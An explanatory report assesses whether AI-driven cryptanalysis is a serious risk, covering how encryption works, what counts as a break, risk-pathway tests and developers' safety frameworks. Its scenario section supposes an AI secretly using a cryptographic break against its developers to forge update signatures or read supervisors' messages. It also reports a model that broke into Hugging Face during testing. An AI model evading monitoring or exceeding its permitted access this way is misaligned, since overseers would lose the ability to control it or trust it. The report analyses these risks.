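# Is AI cryptanalysis a serious risk from advanced AI?

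## What encryption relies on and what counts as breaking it

Cryptography is the use of mathematics to protect information, so that people who share a network with strangers can keep secrets and verify whom they are dealing with. Online banking, messaging and email all depend on it. Cryptanalysis is the search for mathematical ways to defeat a cryptographic algorithm, as opposed to exploiting faults in the software or in the people using it. Both are old, but the cryptography that protects the internet uses a fairly new approach. Its security depends on a handful of mathematical problems that experts believe are hard, though nobody has proved that they are.

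During 2026 AI systems began settling famous open problems in mathematics, and people reasonably asked whether AI might also solve the problems that encryption relies on. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026), an Axios article from the end of November, reported that AI had not publicly broken any widely used encryption algorithm, though rumours of unpublished results were circulating. To understand such news, a reader needs to know what the parts of encryption do and what "broken" means, because people use the word for everything from an academic curiosity to an emergency.

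### One visit to a bank's website

Before a bank's login page appears, the customer's browser and the bank's server use four kinds of primitives, the basic building blocks of cryptography.

The browser and server start with a key exchange, because they share no secret yet and anyone along the route can read what they send. One method is ML-KEM, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted in its *Module-Lattice-Based Key-Encapsulation Mechanism Standard* (2024). One party, here the browser, generates a pair of keys, keeps one private and sends the other in the open. The server uses this public key to produce a fresh secret key and a ciphertext, and sends back only the ciphertext. The browser then uses its private key and the ciphertext to compute the same secret key. An eavesdropper can see the public key and the ciphertext but cannot work out the secret key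 from them, provided the underlying mathematical problem is hard enough.

A shared secret doesn't protect the customer if it is shared with an impostor, so the server also produces a digital signature. It signs a record of the conversation with a private signing key, and the browser checks the signature against the bank's public key. The browser accepts that public key because a certificate authority, a company that vouches for the owners of websites, has signed a certificate tying the key to the bank's name. Only the holder of the private key should be able to make a valid signature, which anyone can check with the public key.

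Signing a long document directly would be slow, so the signer signs a short fingerprint of it instead. A hash function produces this fingerprint, which has the same length however long the input is. Signing the fingerprint is safe as long as nobody can work backwards from a fingerprint to an input that produces it, or find two inputs with the same fingerprint. If the second condition failed, a fraudster could prepare two certificates with matching fingerprints, one harmless and one in the bank's name, get the authority to sign the harmless one, and copy its signature onto the other.

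From then on, both sides hold the same key, and a symmetric cipher uses it to scramble the password, the balance and everything else that passes between them. The usual cipher is AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, which NIST adopted in 2001.

These parts fail in different ways. A 2025 draft of NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management* recommends using a one-time key-exchange key for a single transaction and a private signing key for one to three years. An attacker who recovers the secret from one key exchange can therefore read only that session, even if they recorded it long ago. Recovering the bank's signing key would let them pose as the bank to any customer until the bank withdraws the key.

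### The problems underneath

Key exchange and signatures are forms of public-key cryptography. Each private key has a matching public key, which in principle contains enough information to work out the private one. The only obstacle is the amount of computation required. Each family of schemes relies on its own hardness assumption, the belief that a particular problem takes too much computation to solve in practice.

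RSA, the oldest family still in wide use, relies on factoring being hard. The key's owner multiplies two large secret primes and publishes the product. Finding 61 and 53 from 3,233 takes a little longer than multiplying them to get it. A common RSA key uses a 617-digit product, and nobody has a method that would factor a number that long in a practical amount of time.

Elliptic-curve schemes rely on the discrete logarithm problem. In its simplest form, the problem uses arithmetic that wraps around, as hours do on a clock. On a 17-hour clock, 3 to the fourth power is 81, which wraps around to 13. The problem is to find the exponent, 4, given 3 and 13. Elliptic curves replace multiplication with a rule for adding points on a curve, which makes the problem much harder for keys of the same length.

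ML-KEM and its companion for signatures, ML-DSA, rely on lattice problems being hard to solve. A lattice is a regular grid of points, which in these schemes has hundreds of dimensions. For ML-KEM, the problem is equivalent to solving a large system of linear equations with small random errors added. Without the errors, school algebra would be enough, since an attacker could add and subtract equations until one unknown is left. With them, each addition also combines the errors, which soon hide the answer. Both NIST standards use structured lattices, whose extra algebraic symmetry makes keys smaller but may also give an attacker a weakness to exploit.

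A security proof for such a scheme is usually conditional. It shows that anyone who breaks the scheme could also solve the underlying problem. NIST's *Security (Evaluation Criteria)* says that such proofs generally rest on unproven assumptions, though they can rule out common kinds of attack.

Nobody has proved the assumptions themselves, partly because nobody has settled P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly is also a problem it can solve quickly. Most computer scientists expect the answer to be no. If it were yes, all of public-key cryptography would have attacks that are fast in the technical sense but can still be far too slow to use. That is why Nicky Mouha, a former NIST cryptographer, told Basu and Sabin that cryptography would then be "theoretically breakable, though not necessarily broken in practice".

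But a "no" would not make RSA secure. *Your Bank Account Remains Secure*, a post by the computer scientist Ben Recht (November 30, 2026), explains why by turning factoring into a yes-or-no question: does the number N have a prime factor smaller than k? A computer can confirm a yes by division if it is given the factor. It can confirm a no if it is given all of N's prime factors, by checking that each is prime, that none is smaller than k and that they multiply to N. Problems whose yes and no answers can both be checked quickly usually turn out to have fast algorithms. Recht now knows of only three without one: factoring, discrete logarithms and a problem about knots. A few problems from game theory also belonged to this group until late November, when OpenAI published a fast method for them.

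The pattern suggests that a fast factoring method might exist, but doesn't prove it. It comes largely from optimization problems, for which researchers have many tools that they lack for factoring. It does show how little positive evidence there is that factoring is hard. People trust RSA mainly because many able people have looked for a fast factoring method and have not found one.

The security of symmetric ciphers and hash functions does not rest on a neat mathematical problem. AES with a 128-bit key passes its input through ten rounds of substitution and mixing, and its designers chose those operations to resist every attack they knew of. *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete* (2013) gives an example of a security claim for AES: an attacker who has seen 2^50 outputs and performs 2^100 bit operations gains an advantage of at most about one in two million in telling AES from a random scrambling.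 This claim is a conjecture, and confidence in it comes from years of intensive study. The same paper explains why cryptographers concentrate on a few primitives. Specialists can attack AES for decades, but they cannot do the same for every system that uses it, so cryptographers prove that those systems are safe if AES is.

Cryptanalysts can measure how well a cipher has withstood attack. They practise on weakened versions with fewer rounds, and the gap between the number of rounds they can attack and the number in the full design is the security margin. *Too Much Crypto* (Aumasson, 2019) traces this record for AES. In 1998 the best attack on six rounds took 2^72 steps, and by 2000 it took 2^44. On seven rounds, the best attack still took 2^146 steps after nearly two more decades of work, which is far too many to carry out. This is decent evidence that the known techniques have reached their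 limits, but weaker evidence about techniques nobody has thought of.

### What a large quantum computer would change

Shor's algorithm would break much of today's public-key cryptography if it could be run on a large quantum computer. Nobody has built one, according to Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026). The algorithm factors numbers in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows only as a fixed power of the number's length. The same approach solves discrete logarithms, so it would break both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography.

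Symmetric ciphers would resist quantum attack much better. Grover's algorithm, a quantum method for searching through keys, could in theory find a 128-bit key in about 2^64 steps, where an ordinary search needs 2^128, but those steps have to run one after another. NIST estimates that finding an AES-128 key takes 2^143 gates (elementary operations) on an ordinary computer. On a quantum computer, it takes 2^170 divided by the number of gates the machine can run in sequence. If that number is 2^40, roughly what the designs now envisaged could run in a year, the quantum attack needs 2^130 gates. That is about eight thousand times fewer than on an ordinary computer, but each quantum gate might cost billions of times more than an ordinary one. NIST advises designers to allow for the possibility that this price gap will close.

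The public-key side therefore needs replacing with post-quantum cryptography, which consists of public-key schemes that run on ordinary computers and are meant to resist quantum ones. NIST opened a public competition in 2016, received 82 candidates and drew ML-KEM and ML-DSA from them. A post-quantum scheme avoids the problems that Shor's algorithm solves, but it has no special protection against new attacks that run on ordinary computers. A bank that moves from RSA to ML-KEM gives up an assumption that has a known quantum weakness and takes on one that cryptanalysts have studied for less time. That is one reason the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a group of cryptographers who assessed new AI results on lattices, encourages hybrids in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Hybrids combine schemes with different mathematical foundations,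 and a well-built one stays safe as long as either part does.

### Security levels, and what a step is

Cryptographers measure the strength of a scheme by the work that the best known attack needs. In the definitions that NIST's *security strength* glossary entry collects, a scheme has a security level of S bits if breaking it takes roughly 2^S basic operations. Each extra bit doubles the work, and the doublings add up faster than intuition suggests. Take an attacker who performs 10^12 steps a second, a trillion. 2^64 is about 1.8 × 10^19, so 2^64 steps take 1.8 × 10^7 seconds, or 213 days. The same sum for higher levels gives this:

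| Security level | Steps | Time at 10^12 steps a second |
|---|---|---|
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10^19 | 213 days |
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10^24 | 38,000 years |
| 112 bits | 5.2 × 10^33 | 1.6 × 10^14 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 1.1 × 10^19 years |

A million such machines could try every 80-bit key in two weeks, and NIST no longer accepts 80 bits as enough. The same machines would need about 10^13 years, several hundred times the age of the universe, to try every 128-bit key.

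A key's length is not the same as its security level. AES with a 128-bit key offers about 128 bits of security because the best approach is more or less to try every key. RSA keys have to be much longer because factoring methods are far faster than trying every divisor. In 2026, Eric Lu factored RSA-260, an 862-bit challenge number. The blog post *New RSA number factored* estimates that RSA-260 has about 74 bits of security and that a 2048-bit key, the recommended minimum, has about 107, which makes the larger key about ten billion times more work to break. These estimates assume the factoring methods known today. A better factoring algorithm would lower the security level of every existing RSA key.

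The word "step" is also ambiguous. NIST's glossary defines it as a basic operation "of some sort". In a search for an AES key, one step might mean testing one key, which takes around 30,000 gates by NIST's count. The factoring record set later in 2026 shows how much the definition matters. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) describes how Stephen Weis used Anthropic's AI model Claude to adapt existing software and factored the 896-bit number RSA-896 in ten days, using about 30 years of graphics-processor time. That is equivalent to roughly 1,100 processors running in parallel. At a trillion steps a second each, they would have needed some 200 days for the 2^74 steps of even the smaller RSA-260, so each processor was evidently doing many more of the formula's steps per second than that.

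Step counts also leave out memory and data. Aumasson gives the example of an attack on a 128-bit key that takes 2^100 steps and 2^103 bytes of memory. That is far fewer steps than trying every key, but anyone who could build that much memory could instead build 2^28 processors and try every key in parallel in the same time. Other attacks assume that the victim will encrypt an unrealistic number of messages chosen by the attacker. An attack that takes 2^90 steps may therefore be no easier than one that takes 2^95, once memory and data are counted. For post-quantum schemes, NIST dealt with this by replacing exact bit counts with broad categories, such as "at least as hard to break as AES-128".

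### A scale of breaks

News of a "break" can refer to any of the following, in rough order of how much it should trouble the bank's customer.

1. An attack on toy parameters or reduced rounds defeats a version of the scheme that someone has deliberately made smaller or weaker.
2. A theoretical break of the full scheme beats its claimed security level but is still too costly to carry out.
3. An asymptotic result shows that attacks get cheaper than expected as keys grow very large, and may say nothing about the sizes in use.
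4. A practical break of one key recovers a real key, of a size people use, with computers, data and time that somebody could obtain.
5. A cheap general break does the same to any key, quickly and at little cost.

Attacks on weakened versions of encryption schemes are routine. Paderborn University's *cuda-mpqs* software factors a 100-digit RSA number in under two minutes on a consumer graphics card, but this doesn't threaten banks, because real keys are about six times as long. The seven-round attacks on AES, including an improved one that AI found in 2026, also target a version with fewer rounds than the full cipher. Such attacks are still informative because they show how much security margin the full versions have left.

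Researchers have found a theoretical break of MISTY1, a cipher in an international standard. The attack takes only 2^70 operations, but the attacker must first collect the encryptions of all 2^64 possible input blocks. People sometimes act on theoretical breaks anyway. When researchers cut the estimated strength of an elliptic curve called BN256 from 128 bits to around 100, the internet company Cloudflare and the Zcash cryptocurrency project moved to a stronger curve, while acknowledging that nobody was in practical danger.

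Asymptotic results are the easiest to misread. Suppose the best known attack on a scheme takes 2^(n/2) steps for a key of size n, and somebody finds a new one that takes n^30. The new attack is polynomial, so in theoretical terms the scheme is broken. At n = 256, though, the old attack takes 2^128 steps and the new one takes 2^240. The new attack is faster only once n passes about 545. If everyone uses 256, the scheme is no easier to attack in practice yet, but longer keys no longer add as much security as people thought, and researchers have a new idea to improve. A real example is the quantum algorithm for structured lattices that Anthropic reported in November 2026. CIRG estimates that it would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Asymptotic results have no fixed place on the scale, because they can stay harmless for good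 or be the first sign of something much worse.

The factoring of RSA-896 shows roughly what a practical break of one key involves. An actual computation recovered one secret at a definite price, and breaking another key of that size would cost about the same again. The factoring does not strictly count as a practical break, because 896 bits is well below the recommended minimum and the computation did not weaken any 2048-bit key. At that price, an attacker would reserve the method for valuable targets such as a certificate authority's signing key, rather than use it on an ordinary customer's session.

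An attacker with a general break that takes little computation doesn't have to choose targets. Researchers found such a break in SIKE, a serious candidate in NIST's post-quantum competition. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that they found it "completely broken in an hour on a laptop". The break came late in the competition, after years of expert review but before banks and browsers relied on SIKE.

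Aumasson proposes a similar scale for symmetric ciphers, based on how many steps an attack takes. A 256-bit cipher is "attacked" if the attack takes 2^220 steps, which calls for no action. It is "wounded" at 2^100 steps, which may justify changing the algorithm, and "broken" at 2^80. These thresholds are useful as rough markers, but they apply less well to public-key schemes, where an attack that exploits the scheme's structure can improve greatly all at once.

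### Sound algorithms in faulty code

Everything on that scale concerns the algorithm itself, but many of the failures reported in the news as broken encryption are implementation flaws, which are mistakes in the code or hardware that runs a sound algorithm. In the ROCA flaw, for example, Infineon chips generated RSA primes with a hidden pattern, which let attackers factor keys that would otherwise have been safe. Factoring in general remained as hard as before. Other implementation flaws create side channels, as when a program takes slightly longer if a secret bit is 1, so an attacker who can time it precisely enough can learn that bit.

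NIST warns in the ML-KEM standard that following the standard exactly does not guarantee that an implementation is secure, and that the scheme's guarantees fail if an attacker learns the random numbers used to generate the keys. According to Anthropic, its Claude Mythos Preview model first found coding errors in several major cryptographic libraries, and later found mathematical weaknesses in a candidate signature scheme and in reduced-round AES.

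A customer whose account has been emptied loses the same money whichever kind of fault the attacker used, but the bank has to respond very differently. If a perfect rewrite of the code would stop the attack, the fault is in the implementation, and the bank can patch the code and keep the same algorithm. If the fault is in the mathematics, every correct copy of the algorithm is exposed at once, and the bank and the browser have to agree on a different one.

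## What would make AI cryptanalysis a serious risk pathway

A risk pathway is a chain of events by which advanced AI could lead to large-scale harm. For AI cryptanalysis to cause such harm, roughly four things have to happen. First, an AI system finds a new attack on a cryptographic primitive that people rely on. Second, the attack works on keys of the size people use, at a price somebody can pay. Third, the attack reaches a person, a government or an AI system willing to do harm with it. Fourth, the harm happens before the owners of the affected systems switch to something else.

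"Large-scale" also needs a number. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out the dangerous abilities the company watches for in its models, counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. A gang that used a new factoring method to steal $50 million would ruin some lives but fall far below that threshold. So the question is whether AI cryptanalysis has a real chance of causing harm on that scale that would not have happened anyway.

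### Five tests

A serious risk pathway has to be reasonably probable, and it can't be more probable than its least likely step. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI has a one-in-three chance of finding a new attack on a widely used cryptographic scheme in the next decade, that such an attack has a one-in-five chance of being practical, and that a practical attack has a one-in-four chance of doing great harm before anyone can repair the damage. The probability of all three is 1 in 60. If the chance of the attack being practical is one in two instead, the probability is 1 in 24. People can therefore agree about how good AI is at mathematics and still disagree a good deal about the risk.

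How serious the risk is depends on which cryptographic primitive is broken and how much the attack costs. A cheap, general break of RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography would expose far more people than an attack that costs millions of dollars per key.

The third test is counterfactual contribution, the harm a capability adds beyond what an attacker could already do by other means. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, asks companies in its guidance to identify the stages of an attack where AI help would be necessary or a significant advantage. If a gang can already get into a bank by tricking an employee, a factoring method adds only the harm the gang could not have done that way. This test is harder to pass because ordinary attacks are often cheap.

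The remaining tests are speed relative to repair and whether victims would notice. Defenders seldom hurry to replace an algorithm until they learn that it is weak, so they are exposed for the time it takes to notice the attack plus the time it takes to replace the algorithm. Suppose attackers do $5 billion of damage every month and the replacement takes two years. The total is $120 billion if everyone learns of the attack on the first day, but $300 billion if nobody works out the cause for three years.

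Losses like that could go unexplained for three years because cryptanalysis is unusually easy to miss. An eavesdropper can recover a session key from recorded traffic on their own computers, which leaves nothing in the bank's logs. A forged signature passes the same check as a real one. If money disappears, investigators will probably suspect a stolen password long before they suspect broken cryptography. Upgrading the encryption also can't protect messages that an attacker has already stored. The US National Security Agency (NSA) has said that adversaries are probably collecting encrypted data now to decrypt later, according to Inquisitr's *OpenAI and Anthropic advance own cryptography deadlines after finding math weaknesses* (2026).

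OpenAI uses a similar list to decide which abilities to track. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. "Net new" means that nobody could have produced the same outcome, at that scale and cost, with the tools of about 2021. "Plausible" requires only an identifiable causal path, so it is weaker than a probability test. The list omits whether victims would notice and adds measurability, which is hard to apply to cryptanalysis. A developer can test whether a model rediscovers known attacks, but the surest evidence that it can find an unknown attack comes only after it has found one.

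An impressive result can still fail one of these tests. Anthropic's quantum algorithm for structured lattices fails on counterfactual contribution. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, quotes the company's explanation that the algorithm is dramatically slower than existing methods at real key sizes. An attacker with a large quantum computer would therefore do better against ML-KEM with the existing methods, which are also hopelessly slow. Anthropic tried to extend the algorithm into a practical threat and could not.

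### Four versions of the scenario

The answers depend on who has the attack and what they want, so the table gives a rough judgement for each case. A version passes the last two columns if attackers could do great harm before defenders finish the repair, and if victims would probably not notice.

| Version | Probability | Severity | Counterfactual contribution | Speed relative to repair | Victims don't notice |
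|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI uses a break against its developers' wishes | strained | passes | strained | passes | passes |
| A laboratory or state holds a break privately | passes | strained | mixed | passes | passes |
| A method or capable model becomes widely available | mixed | passes | passes | strained | strained |
| Confidence erodes with no single break | passes | strained | strained | mixed | fails |

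An AI acting against its developers' wishes could do severe harm without stealing any money, for example by forging the signature on a software update or reading its supervisors' messages. OpenAI warns that models able to get around sandboxes (sealed-off test environments) and monitoring could compromise the company's ability to track every other risk. Such an AI would also have good reason to keep any cryptographic break it found secret. The case for this pathway is weakest on probability, because it requires a practical break, an AI with goals its developers did not intend, and enough unsupervised computing power to run the attack.

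The AI also probably wouldn't need cryptanalysis. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. OpenAI was not monitoring the model at the time because it had underestimated the model's abilities. An AI that can do this has less use for a new factoring algorithm. Cryptanalysis might become more useful if software became much harder to attack, since cryptography could then be the weakest part left.

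Private possession has the most evidence, because secret discoveries of this general kind have already happened. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods. They also said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public, so it doesn't follow that anybody has a practical break.

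The need for secrecy limits the harm in this version. An intelligence agency that used a break against everybody every day would soon reveal it, so it would probably save the method for targets it could not reach otherwise. The added harm might then be modest for years but very large in a war, when keeping the secret matters less. States already have many other ways to spy, though few of them leave the target's own systems untouched. It is also unclear whether one holder could keep such a secret for long. Two companies found weaknesses independently within months, and Anthropic and OpenAI themselves point out that laboratories outside the United States are also doing this research.

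If a cheap method became public, criminals would gain a capability that previously only a state might have had, so the counterfactual contribution would be large. Publication would also alert defenders, who could start replacing the algorithm the same day, and victims would know what to suspect. The outcome would depend on whether attackers or defenders moved faster, and on the method's price, because few attackers could afford one that costs millions of dollars per key.

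A capable model could be more dangerous than a single published method because it could look for attacks on less-studied schemes for anyone who asked, and each new attack would need its own repair. Anthropic and OpenAI say they are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop attacks on widely used cryptography. Those safeguards depend on the developer keeping control of the model. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) warns that anyone who obtains a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, may be able to remove its safeguards.

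AI results could erode confidence in cryptography without breaking any scheme. A series of them could each make some scheme look weaker than people thought, even if none led to a practical attack. No secrets would leak, but a bank that wanted to replace its cryptography would no longer know what to replace it with. The lattice papers were a mild case. In the statement that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic said the results lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, while three companion papers raised its confidence in unstructured ones.

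Mowshowitz describes the ten days around those papers, which gave a small preview of what a loss of confidence could look like. On November 25 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that AI laboratories were almost certainly sitting on "bombshells". On December 2 the NSA and other agencies urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography. Two days later Martin Shkreli, a former drug-company executive, claimed online, as a prank, that somebody had proved P = BQP, which would mean that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time whatever quantum computers can, including factoring. OpenAI's Mark Chen had to deny it. Because real discoveries were being kept secret, outsiders had little evidence for judging whether the claim was a joke or a leak.

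*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the week of conflicting warnings rattled markets. According to Inquisitr, posts by Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, set off a sell-off in Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies, although nobody had published a break. The case for severity looks weak because prices can recover, so a fall need not do lasting damage. AI's counterfactual contribution is also doubtful, because quantum computers were going to force most organizations to replace their public-key cryptography anyway. AI mainly makes them do it sooner. Anthropic and OpenAI, for instance, have moved their own deadline from several years away to the first half of 2027. This version of the risk would become much more serious if people also lost confidence in the replacements.

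### How the developers' risk documents treat it

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each publish a document listing the abilities that would make a model dangerous enough to need extra protection. None of these documents includes a threshold specifically for cryptanalysis.

OpenAI would have to treat AI cryptanalysis as part of cybersecurity. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. It reaches "Critical" if it can develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal. A model that broke RSA and then used the break would plausibly meet one or both thresholds, but one that produced only the mathematics,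 and left humans to write the software and choose the targets, would not clearly meet either.

OpenAI has already applied the higher threshold, Critical, for reasons other than cryptanalysis. *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, designated Astra as the first model to reach it, because Astra can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems. Any extra protection against cryptanalysis was therefore a by-product. Constantin reports that OpenAI said in August it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023, because it no longer fits the systems the company is building. Mowshowitz had objected earlier, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, that the framework applies only to specific, named and measurable threats. Such a framework can miss the erosion of confidence, for example, because no test of a single model would detect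 it.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has no cyber threshold. Its thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The misalignment threshold might cover an AI that used a cryptographic break, or any other tool, against its developers. For other cases, the nearest fit is the automated research threshold, which covers AI that could dramatically accelerate top research teams in fields where fast progress might threaten international security. Cryptanalysis looks like such a field, but the policy's examples are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself, and for now Anthropic evaluates only AI research under this threshold. In practice, Anthropic goes further than its policy and tests its models' cryptographic abilities before release, as does OpenAI.

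Google also treats cryptanalysis as part of cybersecurity, but with a broader threshold. A model reaches it by helping with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. This covers a mathematical break that somebody could use in an attack, as well as a software exploit. Google's reasoning about how to protect such a model fits cryptanalysis less well. It recommends guarding the model against insiders and well-resourced criminals, and thinks stronger security is probably not worth the harm to innovation, because automated defence and social adaptation could limit the damage if somebody stole the model. That is reasonable for software, which a company can often patch alone, but replacing an algorithm takes agreement between everyone who uses it, and the messages an attacker has already recorded stay exposed.

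All of these thresholds concern what a model can do. Once an attack on an algorithm has been written down, it can be used without the model that found it, so a thief might need only a few pages of notes. Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to their findings and tightened security around their most capable models, but none of the published thresholds covers how a company should guard such a discovery.

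## Why many cryptographers doubt AI will break strong cryptography

Many cryptographers expect AI to fail at the first two steps of the pathway, finding a new attack on an important scheme and making it practical. They have several separate reasons, which apply more strongly to symmetric ciphers and hash functions than to public-key schemes.

### Decades of unsuccessful attacks

The computer scientist Steven Bellovin notes in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) that mathematicians have studied factoring for about 350 years. Cryptanalysts have been attacking AES since 1998. Anyone who publicly broke either would become famous, so if there were an easy attack, somebody would probably have found it by now. Anthropic and OpenAI agree in their joint statement that systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them.

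However, few people have ever tried to break cryptographic schemes. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026), a set of 191 codebreaking tasks for AI models, describes cryptanalysis as the work of a small community of human experts. Those experts concentrated on famous targets, and AI has already found attacks they missed on others. Two of the models tested on the benchmark independently found a way to recover the full key of SpoC, a cipher from a NIST competition for small devices, and nobody seems to have published that attack before. HAWK, a candidate signature scheme, went through two years of expert review before Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack in 60 hours.

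Years are also a poor measure of how hard people have tried. Suppose a problem has resisted 25 years of attack and we know nothing else about it. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, gives a probability of about one half that another 25 years of the same effort would succeed. If AI did 250 years' worth of work, it would be about 91%.

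That is too pessimistic about AES. People try their most promising ideas first, so later hours of work usually achieve less than earlier ones, and cryptanalysts also know how far their attacks have got. Fluri and colleagues put the best published attacks on five, six and seven rounds of AES at about 2^16, 2^40 and 2^99 steps. The last figure is far below the 2^146 in Aumasson's 2019 survey, but the 2^99 attack also needs 2^97 blocks of data, so nobody could run it. The number of steps rises steeply with each round, and the full cipher has ten. Factoring has no such gradient, only a long history of slow improvement. So survival alone is weak evidence of security against an attacker who can do far more work than everybody before it, and the doubters need a reason why the extra work wouldn't help.

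### Ciphers designed to have no structure

Aumasson (2026) gives the most detailed reason in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, a post published three days after Anthropic announced its attacks on HAWK and seven-round AES. He helped design BLAKE3, a widely used hash function, and wasn't worried when a friend asked whether Mythos would break it.

He did not think the AI work was hype, though. He called the HAWK attack a meaningful break, and the AES attack noteworthy because new results on AES are so rare. He agreed with Anthropic that researchers should formalize their attack techniques, since too many papers describe the same thing in their own notation. He had also used large language models to check the security proofs in papers from EUROCRYPT 2026, a leading cryptography conference, and they found problems in most of them, though a result can be true even if its proof is faulty. But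 he thought the most significant part of the AES work might be that Mythos found no stronger attack, let alone one on all ten rounds.

His main argument is that most public-key schemes have structure an attacker can reason about, much as a mathematician attacking a conjecture can reason about objects with known properties, while designers of symmetric ciphers and hash functions try to remove such structure. Aumasson quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who compares designing a symmetric cipher to dragging a tractor into quicksand and burying it under cement. The hash function BLAKE3, for example, is essentially a long sequence of three operations: adding numbers, rotating their bits, and XOR, which compares two strings bit by bit and marks where they differ. Addition is simple in ordinary arithmetic, but carries make it messy bit by bit; the reverse is true of XOR, which is simple only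 bit by bit. After enough alternation between the two, there should be no simple way to describe the whole computation.

Aumasson also thinks there are few kinds of attack left to discover. The standard ways of using a cipher are provably secure if the cipher is, so an attacker has to break the cipher itself. Nearly every attack on a cipher itself is a form of differential cryptanalysis, in which the attacker encrypts pairs of inputs that differ in a chosen way and looks for a bias in how the outputs differ. Researchers have spent thousands of hours looking for such attacks, and most of that work went unpublished because it failed. Much of the work is also experimental. Cryptanalysts measure a bias of perhaps one in a thousand, often without knowing why it exists, and infer smaller ones that would take too many samples to measure. Aumasson thinks having to design, run and interpret such experiments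 makes the job harder for a language model.

This last point looks the weakest. Anthropic's AES search ran on software that let Claude propose hypotheses and test them by experiment for days, and AI agents do this kind of sustained work cheaply. The claim about explored territory is also less convincing for ciphers outside the top few. The best published attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher in an international standard for small devices, took 2^86 steps. Anthropic reports that Mythos found one that runs on a desktop computer in under an hour.

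A more general reason for caution is that a whole class of attack can stay out of public view for a long time. Academic researchers did not know about differential cryptanalysis until around 1990, although the designers of DES, an earlier US standard cipher, had quietly used it in the 1970s. When designers say that a cipher has no structure, they mean that neither they nor anyone they know of has noticed any.

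Spare rounds are the insurance against this. An attacker with a new idea still has to push it through every round of the full cipher. Schneier (2026), in *The Future of AI Cryptanalysis*, says he has more faith than Green in the over-engineering that cryptographers tend to do. The amount of insurance varies a lot, however. These are attacks at or near the limit of what researchers had published when Fluri and colleagues compiled their list:

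| Cipher | Rounds attacked | Rounds in full | Spare rounds | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128 | 7 | 10 | 3 | 2^99 |
| ChaCha | 7 | 20 | 13 | 2^148 |
| Speck-32/64 | 14 | 22 | 8 | 2^61 |
| Skinny-64/64 | 17 | 32 | 15 | 2^62 |
| Present-80 | 29 | 31 | 2 | 2^79 |

Extending attacks by two more rounds would be a minor research result for ChaCha, which protects a good deal of web traffic, but a theoretical break of the full cipher for Present, another international standard for small devices. Aumasson excludes some newer hash functions, such as Poseidon, from his argument about structure. Their designers gave them a clean algebraic form to work efficiently inside cryptographic proof systems, and attackers may be able to exploit that form. So the argument applies much better to a handful of conservative, heavily studied designs than to symmetric cryptography in general.

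Aumasson has also argued for years that the security margins are too large. His 2019 paper proposed fewer rounds for AES, ChaCha and SHA-3, and BLAKE3 has fewer rounds than its predecessor. *Too Much Crypto explained*, a summary that GPT 5.5 drafted and he heavily edited, compares current practice to building every highway bridge to carry aircraft carriers. It also notes that future attacks are notoriously hard to predict. His two positions are consistent because he thinks no realistic attacker will come close. But anyone who finds the spare rounds reassuring because AI might discover a new attack has a good reason to keep them, and they make encryption only somewhat slower.

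### Machine learning and statistical patterns

An older argument is that machine learning is the wrong tool for breaking ciphers. A neural network learns by finding statistical regularities in examples, and the output of a good cipher looks random. Decrypting with an AES key that has 127 of its 128 bits right produces the same sort of gibberish as decrypting with one that has half of them right, so a network in training gets no signal that its guesses are getting closer.

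Researchers have tested AI cryptanalysis on weakened ciphers. Fluri and colleagues trace one line of this work to Aron Gohr, who in 2019 trained a neural network on Speck-32/64, a small cipher with 22 rounds. The network had to tell whether pairs of ciphertexts came from inputs with a particular difference or were random. It was right about 93% of the time after five rounds but only 51% after eight, where guessing would score 50%. Gohr combined networks like this with a key search to attack 11 rounds in roughly 2^38 steps, a clear improvement on earlier work. Two years later, Adrien Benamira and colleagues showed that the network relied on regularities in the last few rounds, and they matched its accuracy without a neural network. By 2023, conventional methods had reached 14 rounds, though they needed many more steps.

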